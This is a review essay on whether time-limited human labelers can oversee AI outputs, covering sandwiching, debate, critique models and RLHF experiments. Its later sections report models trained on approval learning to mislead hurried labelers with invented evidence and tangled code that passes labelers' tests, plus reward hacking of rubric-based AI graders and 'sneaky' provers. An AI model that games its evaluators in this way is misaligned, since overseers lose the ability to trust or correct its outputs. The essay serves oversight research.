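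One labeler in the QuALITY group, however, scored 89% without help in the same five minutes. Bowman and colleagues excluded this person, along with an MMLU labeler who scored 84%, because both outperformed the model and sandwiching requires labelers who don't. They couldn't rule out cheating but thought the QuALITY labeler was probably an unusually fast reader. Including that person would have raised the group's unaided average from 49% to 57%, still below the assistant's score.

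The exclusion is reasonable for a test of sandwiching, but it makes the assistant look more useful than it would be to an unselected group. Someone who is right 89% of the time has little to gain from an assistant that is right at most 67% of the time. A time limit that severely hampers most labelers may hardly affect a few, and a platform that sets one limit for everybody will have both kinds of labeler.

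### Is lack of time like lack of expertise?

Researchers use sandwiching to study what will happen when AI systems understand things that their supervisors don't. A serious objection to using time limits for this purpose is that a hurried reader who can't find the answer can still recognize it, since checking a quotation takes a few seconds and no special knowledge. Someone who lacks expertise can't check the assistant's claim quickly, and may not understand the evidence even when it is on the screen.

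In the MMLU half of the experiment, one labeler had to say which leadership style got the most work out of people in a well-known 1939 study. The labeler asked the assistant about one style at a time, restarting the conversation between styles to catch contradictions. In two conversations the assistant ranked authoritarian leadership behind a more participatory style, so the labeler chose democratic. The correct answer was authoritarian. The labeler had questioned the assistant sensibly but had no text to search.

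With the assistant, QuALITY labelers' average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%. MMLU labelers' confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75%. Voting corrects mistakes only when people make different ones. On MMLU, it added nine points when labelers worked alone but under three when they all had the same assistant, so they had probably picked up some of the same errors from it. On QuALITY, where labelers could check what the assistant told them, voting added nine points to the assisted scores.

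It is also doubtful that the MMLU gain involved much checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that MMLU labelers sent more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they were right (4.5). They suggest that labelers answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the others. Difficult questions might produce the same pattern by taking more messages, but simple arithmetic supports the suggestion. A labeler who knows some answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 57.2% by knowing about 43% of them. If that labeler copies an assistant that is right 57.2% of the time on the remaining questions, the expected score is

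0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

The labelers scored 75.4%. The calculated score is somewhat high because it assumes the assistant does as well on questions the labeler can't answer as on the others. For QuALITY, the same method gives 72%, below the 76.8% labelers scored, so looking things up may have helped there. But it gives 77% if we use the assistant's best score, 66.9%.

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments in which labelers lacked knowledge of the subject. They gave 192 people two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Without help, people were right 55% of the time. When they could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, they were right 71% of the time and took a median of about seven minutes per question. Copying the model's own answers would have been more accurate, since it had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked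 directly.

More time and a search engine didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4, a stronger model, was also right on 75% of that experiment's questions, and the freelancers were right on 73% or 74%, depending on whether GPT-4 had suggested what to look up. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They seem to have treated anything that supported part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

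The same experiment gives defenders of time limits some support, because it suggests that a lack of expertise is partly a lack of time. Ten other people researched the questions for the same 20 minutes without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Laypeople without help were only slightly better than chance on such questions before doing any research, so the 20 minutes made them much more competent. Two of the ten reached 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to establish much, however.

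The better defence of time limits in experiments is that many real supervisors are short of time. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, point out that people who direct AI programming tools are held back by the time and effort it takes to spell out what they want, as well as by what they don't know. The Google rater who had 15 minutes to fact-check 500 words was also short of time. A timed experiment tests the problem such people actually have, rather than using the time limit as a substitute for some other weakness.

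That defence is convincing for labeling work where the evidence is available and the labeler could understand it. It is much less convincing for claims about supervising systems that know more than any person, because the five-minute readers could still tell a good answer from a bad one once the assistant had pointed to the evidence, the ability that matters most in such supervision. A timed test would be more like a test of missing expertise if it used questions of interpretation, which no single quotation settles.

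### Reading tests after QuALITY

Sandwiching also requires the model to do worse than the experts, and on QuALITY it very probably no longer does. The leaderboard on NYU MLL's *QuALITY* page, run by the group that made the dataset, has a June 2023 entry in which GPT-4, with a system for retrieving relevant passages, got 82.6% of the questions right. Individual labelers working with their assistant had got 76.8% a year earlier. The best entry, from September 2024, scored 83.1%, and the leaderboard includes no models from 2025 or 2026.

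Models have since become much better at reading, according to newer tests. In *GACC-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost perfectly on questions about long documents when it had the full text. *ResearchQA* (2026) reports that current models can easily find a single passage in a scientific paper, but that questions that require combining several passages still separate good systems from weak ones.

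If a model reads as well as an untimed person, a labeler with five minutes can do little except copy its answers. QuALITY has another weakness as a test of reading. Its stories and most of its answers are public, so a model may remember them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses the dataset to ask models about a story after giving them only its title and author.

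Harder documents could restore the gap. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) uses texts of at least 128,000 tokens, about the length of 25 QuALITY stories, and leading models' scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. A person would need most of a working day to read that much, so even labelers with an hour would still depend on help.

Checking the assistant's evidence would also be harder than it was with a short story. In *DocScope* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79% of questions about long documents correctly. It had an F1 score of 88 out of 100 for finding the right page, but scored only 40 for marking the exact part of the page that held the evidence. In *VELD-QA* (2026), even the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did 2.3 to 4.8 points worse when they had to read a whole document than when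 they received only the relevant pages.

Most later oversight experiments have looked for a different kind of gap between judge and AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They object to creating a gap through a single advantage, such as access to a text the judge can't see, because a more capable model may also be more persuasive. When one AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, people's accuracy was essentially unchanged, going from 51% to 49%.

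Jain and colleagues instead selected by item, giving their fact-checking labelers only the 611 sentences on which the model's confidence was 75% or lower, where people could still improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) replaces the human judge with a weaker AI model.

Zhou and colleagues kept the sandwiching setup but changed the task to writing requirements for a website. Their system asks the user a series of short questions, mostly answered by choosing or ranking options, and then writes the full document. With GPT-5, the documents met 67% of the user's hidden requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary chat. This looks like a promising way to use a busy person's time, but the user in the main experiment was simulated by a language model, which has no deadline and doesn't get tired of answering questions.

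## Do arguments and critiques help a labeler who has only minutes?

Written arguments have done little to help hurried labelers who could also look at the source text, but short quotations from that text made them faster and more accurate. The most likely reason is that a labeler can look up a quotation in seconds, but has to compare an argument with the evidence before knowing whether to believe it. Critiques help people find more errors, sometimes in much less time, but most studies of them set no time limit.

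### What it costs to read help

A critique can't help until the labeler has read it and decided whether it is right, and under a time limit those seconds come out of the labeler's own work. Suppose the limit is T seconds, and reading and checking the critique takes r of them. The critique raises accuracy only if

A_c(T − r) > A(T),

where A(T) is the accuracy of a labeler who works alone for T seconds, and A_c(T − r) is the accuracy of one who knows what the critique said and has T − r seconds left. Thirty seconds of reading uses up a third of a 90-second limit but only a tenth of a five-minute one.

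Critiques also contain false alarms. If checking one comment takes c seconds and a share p of the comments are sound, the labeler spends c/p seconds on average to find each sound comment. If half the comments are sound and each check takes one minute, that is two minutes. Reading the critique is worthwhile if the labeler would need longer than that to find an equally serious error alone.

### Ninety seconds with a story

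In debate, an oversight method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the person may be able to judge answers that would be too hard to check alone. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a one-round version with people in place of the AI systems. Fourteen freelance writers read stories from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, and the writers could attach one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. They earned a bonus whenever a labeler chose their answer.

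The 194 labelers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had unlimited time to read the question and its two possible answers. They then started a 90-second timer, which revealed the story. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw quotations for each answer, which they could click to find in the text. In the third they saw the arguments as well. When the timer ran out, the story and any quotations or arguments disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

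Labelers were most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with only the story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that hurried readers often chose and patient readers rated the most tempting. On these questions, labelers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with quotations alone and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Their median times were 69, 54 and 57 seconds, respectively. Compared with the story, quotations alone saved labelers 15 seconds and raised accuracy by about five points, even though half of the quotations came from writers defending a wrong answer.

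Labelers took only three seconds longer when they were shown arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length come to about 170 words, which takes some 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Unless the arguments were much shorter than that, most labelers must have skimmed them or read them instead of something else. In a survey of 91 labelers, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Neither group was reliably more accurate, but labelers who said they read the quotations did better than those who didn't.

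The arguments influenced labelers' choices. For every ten extra words in an argument, labelers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length didn't indicate which answer was right.

In pilot rounds, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60 and 120 seconds as well as 90, and found almost no difference in accuracy. Extra time helped most when labelers had only the story, as one would expect if quotations reduce the searching they have to do. The researchers concluded that lack of reading time was probably not why the arguments didn't help more, though they allowed that two minutes might still be too short.

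The pay in the main experiment may be another reason for caution, because it gave labelers who wanted to earn as much as possible per hour good reason to stop early. They earned 15 cents per question and 40 cents more if they were right. Someone who took 57 seconds and was right 72% of the time earned about 46 cents a minute, while someone who took the full 90 seconds and was always right would have earned about 37 cents a minute. If the pilot labelers had similar incentives, a longer limit may not have made them read much more.

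### Five minutes and a rebuttal

The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, which might have removed debate's main advantage. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a new group of writers added a counter-argument to each argument. The team also hired labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept the more accurate half of an initial group of 32.

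The time limit was based on how long people took in a pilot. The better labelers spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments and quotations, 56 seconds on the counter-arguments and 117 seconds once they could look at the story. A quarter of the responses took longer than 101 seconds at the first stage, and a quarter took longer than 195 seconds with the story. Those two figures add up to almost five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment in the main experiment, so few labelers probably ran out of time.

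Arguments still didn't help. Labelers with the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time. When they also had arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4% of the time. In both cases, they otherwise abstained. After the counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that a longer time limit would make arguments worth the time they take to read.

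Changing the reward for abstaining had a larger effect. The bonuses at first made it worthwhile to answer when a labeler was at least 60% sure. When the researchers raised that threshold to 75%, abstentions on the first judgment rose from 7% or 8% to between 23% and 26%. Wrong answers fell to about 13% or 14% of all judgments, whether or not labelers saw arguments. Of the answers labelers gave, 82% were right in both conditions, compared with 81% without arguments and 78% with them under the earlier bonuses. Rewarding caution may therefore remove the slight harm that arguments do, but somebody else then has to label about a quarter of the items.

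The researchers read a sample of the arguments, and their findings suggest why the arguments added so little. On factual questions, writers defending the right answer mostly pointed to a passage that settled the question, so the quotation alone could be enough. On questions about a story's mood or message, both sides could make a plausible case, and a hurried labeler had no quick way to choose between them.

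### Why debate has worked elsewhere

Later experiments with debate have had better results, but longer judging time doesn't seem to be the reason. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known science and technology, people chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate took about two and a half minutes to read. That is longer than Parrish's first labelers had but well within the limit in the follow-up.

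The two experiments compared arguments with different alternatives, however. Parrish's labelers could search the story, and the experiment compared arguments with that search. Carro's participants had no source text, and the researchers compared their answers with their own earlier beliefs. Spending two minutes reading a debate is better than doing nothing, but it may not be better than spending them looking at the evidence.

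Hiding the source also seems to explain earlier successes. Carro and colleagues note that on QuALITY, debate beat advice from a single arguer when the debaters could read the story and the labelers couldn't. When both had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat answering directly. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also hid the story from the judge, except for the debaters' quotations, and found that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also used AI judges, so neither result shows how much time debate takes a human labeler.

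These results may still matter for some hurried labelers. A labeler with 90 seconds and a 200-page file is in much the same position as one who can't see the file, and arguments that quote it might be the only practical way to learn what it contains.

Arguments may also protect against overreliance. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people questioned GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Those who did were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they moved less strongly towards the answer the model favoured, and they were clearly more accurate on the questions it got wrong. This was an exploratory finding, and participants read the arguments in addition to having a long conversation. Someone with a one-minute limit would have to skip the conversation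 to read them.

### Critiques and the time they take

A critique is usually narrower than an argument for a whole answer. It identifies a particular sentence or line of code as wrong, which the labeler can often check in one place. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Labelers then tried to list every fault in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Those with assistance saw up to eight critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

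The researchers set no time limit and told labelers to take long enough to find all the faults at least 90% of the time. With assistance, labelers found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted to mislead readers, and labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so assistance doesn't seem to have made labelers much less careful. Assisted labelers submitted more invalid critiques in total because they submitted more critiques overall.

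In an earlier trial, the team varied the number of critiques on screen. The last column below shows the average time divided by the average number of faults found.

| Model critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Faults found | Minutes per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

Labelers took no longer with four critiques than with none, perhaps because the critiques replaced some of their own searching. Going from four to eight added 0.44 minutes and another 0.25 faults, or about 1.8 minutes per extra fault. That is still much less than the 8.5 minutes per fault for labelers working alone, but a labeler with a tight limit would do better with a few critiques, the most useful ones first. The differences in time are small enough that they could be due to chance.

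Saunders and colleagues also tried showing labelers where to look. When the model supplied supporting quotations that labelers could jump to in the text, labelers saved a little under a minute and found the same number of faults. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time and needed nothing more from the model.

In OpenAI's next major critique study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in computer code. The reviews were much longer, with contractors who had a median of five years' Python programming experience taking a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Some started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their reviews covered the serious problems more completely than those of contractors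 working alone, but also included more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The 50-minute median doesn't show whether the comments saved time, and a reviewer with five minutes could hardly have filtered them as thoroughly.

Another use of CriticGPT is more relevant to labelers in a hurry. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, and asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found something serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT selected which answers people rechecked, but that selection is itself useful when there isn't time to check everything twice.

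AI findings can also slow people down. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated video advertisements, a review took a median of 4.1 minutes when an AI system's findings were shown and 2.9 minutes when they were hidden. A majority of reviewers with the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while the average reviewer without them did so in 26%. A majority and an average aren't directly comparable, and reviewers could copy a finding into their own marks by clicking a thumbs-up, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Time alone doesn't explain the gap, because reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes without the findings marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the assisted majority on the same advertisements.

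Advice about what to check can also be a poor use of time. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to look up during their 20 minutes of research. Experts thought only about 40% of those questions were likely to help. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, in which people earned a bonus for right answers and could research for longer.

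### FactReview and its list of errors

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest recent claim for critique-like help, in scientific peer review. It describes a system that splits a research paper into separate claims, checks them against the literature and the paper's own reasoning, and can run the paper's code. The system's report lists flawed claims first, then doubtful ones, and links each to its evidence. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers under three conditions, with a different student reviewing a given paper in each condition. Review time was measured from opening the paper to submitting the review, so it included reading the report and checking the evidence.

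Working alone, the students found an average of 5.6 issues from a reference list in 95.6 minutes. With reports from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes, and with FactReview they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. That is one issue every 17 minutes alone, every 4.7 minutes with Codex and every 2.6 minutes with FactReview. These times don't include generating the reports, which could take either system up to an hour per paper.

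The reference list gives FactReview an advantage because the annotators started with claims that FactReview's own software had proposed. They compared these with the full paper, removed invalid claims, added missing ones and decided which were flawed or questionable. If both the software and the annotators had missed a claim, a student who found a problem with it would have received no credit. FactReview's reports probably also divided a paper into claims in much the same way as the list did.

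The lists were also long. The papers with complete lists, from which these 36 came, averaged at least 23 issues each, according to Yue and colleagues' totals. Even with FactReview, the students reported well under half that number. Counting matches favours a reviewer who reports many small problems over one who reports two fatal ones, and it doesn't penalize unfounded criticism.

Other results in the study suggest a real benefit, but a smaller one than the headline figures. FactReview recovered 74.6% of the specific concerns that human reviewers had raised publicly about 222 papers, compared with 68.3% for Codex. FactReview's software had no part in proposing those concerns. Students who checked FactReview's findings that people had missed accepted 84.6% of them. But its reports covered only 77.2% of the confirmed problems that people had found on their own, so a reviewer who relied entirely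 on the report would miss almost a quarter of those problems.

The bias would have to be very large to cancel the gain in speed. Even if the students working alone had found twice as many issues as they got credit for on the list, they would still have needed 8.5 minutes for each. The faster reviews may not have been as good overall, though, because someone who finishes in 25 minutes has probably read much less of the paper.

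### Which help pays for its reading time

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence about help that people can check quickly. It covers debt cases in which the defendant never responds and a court must check the creditor's papers. The files average about 55 pages, and attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed such cases with more time and resources than the court's staff have. Some had an assistant that recommended a finding on whether each legal requirement was met and highlighted the supporting quotations or tables in the file.

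With the assistant, the students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were greatest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by as much as 62% and time by as much as 34%. The answer key came from three independent human annotations of each case, so, unlike FactReview's list, it didn't start from the assistant's output. The students also saw recommendations, so the gains can't be attributed to the quotations alone. But Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

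Help seems to be worth the time it takes to read when it replaces a search and the labeler can check it on the spot. Quotations were worth the time within 90 seconds, and recommendations linked to quotations were worth it for law students who were in less of a hurry than court staff. A short critique that points to an exact place probably would be too, but researchers have mostly tested critiques on people with no time limit. An argument is the kind of help least worth reading for a labeler who can open the source, because the labeler spends time reading it and still has nearly all the checking to do.

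## What happens when outputs are trained to convince hurried labelers?

A model trained on hurried labelers' judgments can learn to make its mistakes harder to find instead of making fewer of them. In a 2024 experiment, labelers with a few minutes per item approved wrong answers and programs much more often after the models were trained to get simulated human approval. Critics later found that the reading-comprehension half of the experiment gave the model almost no chance to learn the right answers, so that half probably exaggerates the danger. A different kind of training can keep solutions easy to judge within 45 seconds, but the model then solves fewer problems.

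### How a missed error earns a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers judge a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A labeler who has three minutes will usually miss an error that takes four minutes to find. The reward model then learns to give high scores to outputs with such errors, and the first model learns to produce more of them.

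Suppose a share q of the outputs is correct, and labelers approve a share a of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

qa + (1 − q)f.

Training can raise approval by increasing the share of outputs that are correct, the share of correct outputs that labelers approve, or the share of wrong outputs that they approve (the false positive rate). Raising the false positive rate is what does harm. Suppose half the outputs are correct, and labelers approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. Raising the false positive rate to 65% increases approval to 72.5%. To get the same increase from better answers, the model would have to be right 81% of the time instead of 50%. When a task is hard for the model, learning to make more convincing mistakes may be much easier than learning to answer correctly.

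Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more general result, adapted from the economics of employment contracts. A model divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation measures only some of them. If the evaluation influences the model at all, the unmeasured qualities get less effort than the developer would want, or at most the same amount. For example, suppose two qualities are equally important, only one is measured, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. A model that gives equal weight to the evaluation and to what the developer wants then spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, instead of half on each.

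Wang and Huang don't discuss time limits, but a limit has a similar effect because it determines which qualities a labeler has time to check. Their proof gives only the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how strongly the evaluation drives the model, which has to be measured.

### Three minutes per answer, ten per program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about texts from the reading dataset QuALITY and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems.

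Labelers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the text. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Labelers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

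The reading model's training had two versions, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
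|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rates in the last column cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first row, labelers ended up wrong more than half the time.

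Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of labelers, depending on the task and reward, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. Lower effort doesn't explain the reading result either, since labelers used the full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on outputs from after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. These times suggest that the limits were tight. Readers who used all their time might well have caught more errors if they'd had longer, though the experiment can't confirm it.

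The programs show most clearly how an error can go unnoticed until a labeler's time runs out. In a pilot, labelers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests. The reward didn't penalize bugs that those two tests missed. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a labeler wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The programs written after training also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made bugs slower to find by reading. In one case, the program written after training passed 27% of the official tests and the one written before passed 58%, but only the earlier program failed the labeler's tests.

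On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Searching the text, as Bowman's labelers did, would have quickly exposed invented quotations but not selective ones.

### What the experiment leaves open about time

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results can't show whether labelers would have resisted the trained models with half an hour or done even worse with one minute.

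The task-specific reward was based on judgments from an earlier experiment whose labelers had no time limit, and the program reward came from automatic tests, so the hurried labelers supplied neither. This experiment shows that training against flawed stand-ins for human judgment can produce outputs that fool hurried people, but not that haste caused the flaws in those stand-ins. To test that, researchers would have to collect judgments of the same outputs under, say, three-minute and thirty-minute limits, train a model on each set, and compare the errors that go unnoticed.

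The program reward's scores correlated with the hurried labelers' verdicts at 0.59, while actual correctness correlated with them at 0.49. Two labelers' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the program reward matched a labeler's verdicts nearly as well as another labeler did.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The strongest published criticism concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models scored each argument without seeing the text it was about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. An appendix table in Wen's paper shows that the passage was not among the reward models' inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences.

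The model in training was also at a disadvantage, because the code cut each text to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In the approval formula, q could therefore hardly rise, so the model could earn more reward mainly through persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

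They then reran the training with the general reward, gave both models the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed at about 50% in the original run. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text.

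The rerun didn't cover the task-specific reward or the programs, and nobody judged the new model's outputs under a time limit. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more misleading on the other 28%. The critics dispute only that ordinary training would produce outputs like the original ones. They don't dispute that those outputs fooled people.

Their criticism of the programming task is milder. The model saw an incomplete problem description in roughly a third of cases, and its 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code. But computing the reward involved running the programs, so it depended partly on whether they were correct. This task provides the more credible evidence of the two.

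According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the missing information as part of the design, because human evaluators work with limited information too. This is partly right, since a reward model without the text resembles a labeler with no time to open it. But Wen's labelers had three minutes, and before training they rejected more than half of the wrong answers, presumably in some cases by looking at the text. The original experiment and the rerun are best read as two extremes, one with a reward based on no checking and the other with a reward based on full access to the text. Labelers with a few minutes fall between them, and no experiment has tested rewards from that range.

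### AI graders that approve too easily

Recent work with AI graders suggests how much a partly reliable check can deteriorate during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. An AI grader marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the score was the reward. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers, but their scores were not used in training.

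Before the model was trained, the weaker of two graders, GPT-4o-mini, seemed tolerable. It disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of the medical criteria, and in 10% of its judgments it gave credit that the majority rejected. During training, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of the medical criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit, from 39% at first to 65% by the end. These percentages have a different denominator from the 10%, but their rise means that less and less of the improvement was genuine. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved for 200 training steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

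With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected new credits stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They credited a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted an answer that was on topic but missed the precise point. A hurried labeler might well make the same mistakes, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test people.

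If labelers get worse in a similar way, an error rate measured on ordinary outputs will be too low once a model has trained on their verdicts. An employer would have to measure the rate again on the new model's outputs.

More careful checking doesn't protect qualities that nobody asked the checker to assess. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the criteria preferred the model after training, while judges who assessed answers as a whole preferred the version from before training. After training, answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Wang and Huang's model predicts this pattern.

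### Training solutions that people can judge in 45 seconds

Training might also make errors easier to find in the time available, rather than harder. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. They call a solution legible if people can accept it when it is right without also accepting similar-looking wrong ones.

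A model was first rewarded only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions under a strict 45-second limit, without a calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments, balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. People were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness than on solutions the model wrote before that training. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

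The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on examples from both roles, so errors that fooled it in one round become training data for the next. A fixed reward model would keep rewarding those errors.

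Over successive rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, more of these solutions were correct, and they were as legible as those from before training, though no more so. The training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier a tenth of that size, or one as large as the prover, led to solutions that were hard to follow.

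The training made the model less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained with the game solved 60% of problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained for correctness alone. At those rates, the legible model makes twice as many errors (40 per 100 problems rather than 20), so labelers would have to miss its errors less than half as often for fewer to get past them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people made nearly twice as many judging errors on the correctness-only solutions. If that ratio held for missed errors, about the same number would get past labelers with either model, and the legible model would still solve fewer problems.

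The game may also produce errors that fool people, though this is less certain. Labelers got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected their accuracy.

Wen and colleagues' results fit Kirchner's first result. When they rewarded their models for true correctness, false positives rose much less than under the original rewards. But on the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and labelers often answered that they were unsure. Rewarding correctness seems to remove much of the pressure to mislead, but it doesn't reward clarity.

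Both approaches need known correct answers for training, but developers often rely on labelers because they don't have those answers. Kirchner and colleagues also used easy, standardized problems and, in their main test, a single time limit. Results from a 45-second check of a short calculation may not apply to a three-minute check of an argument about a long document.

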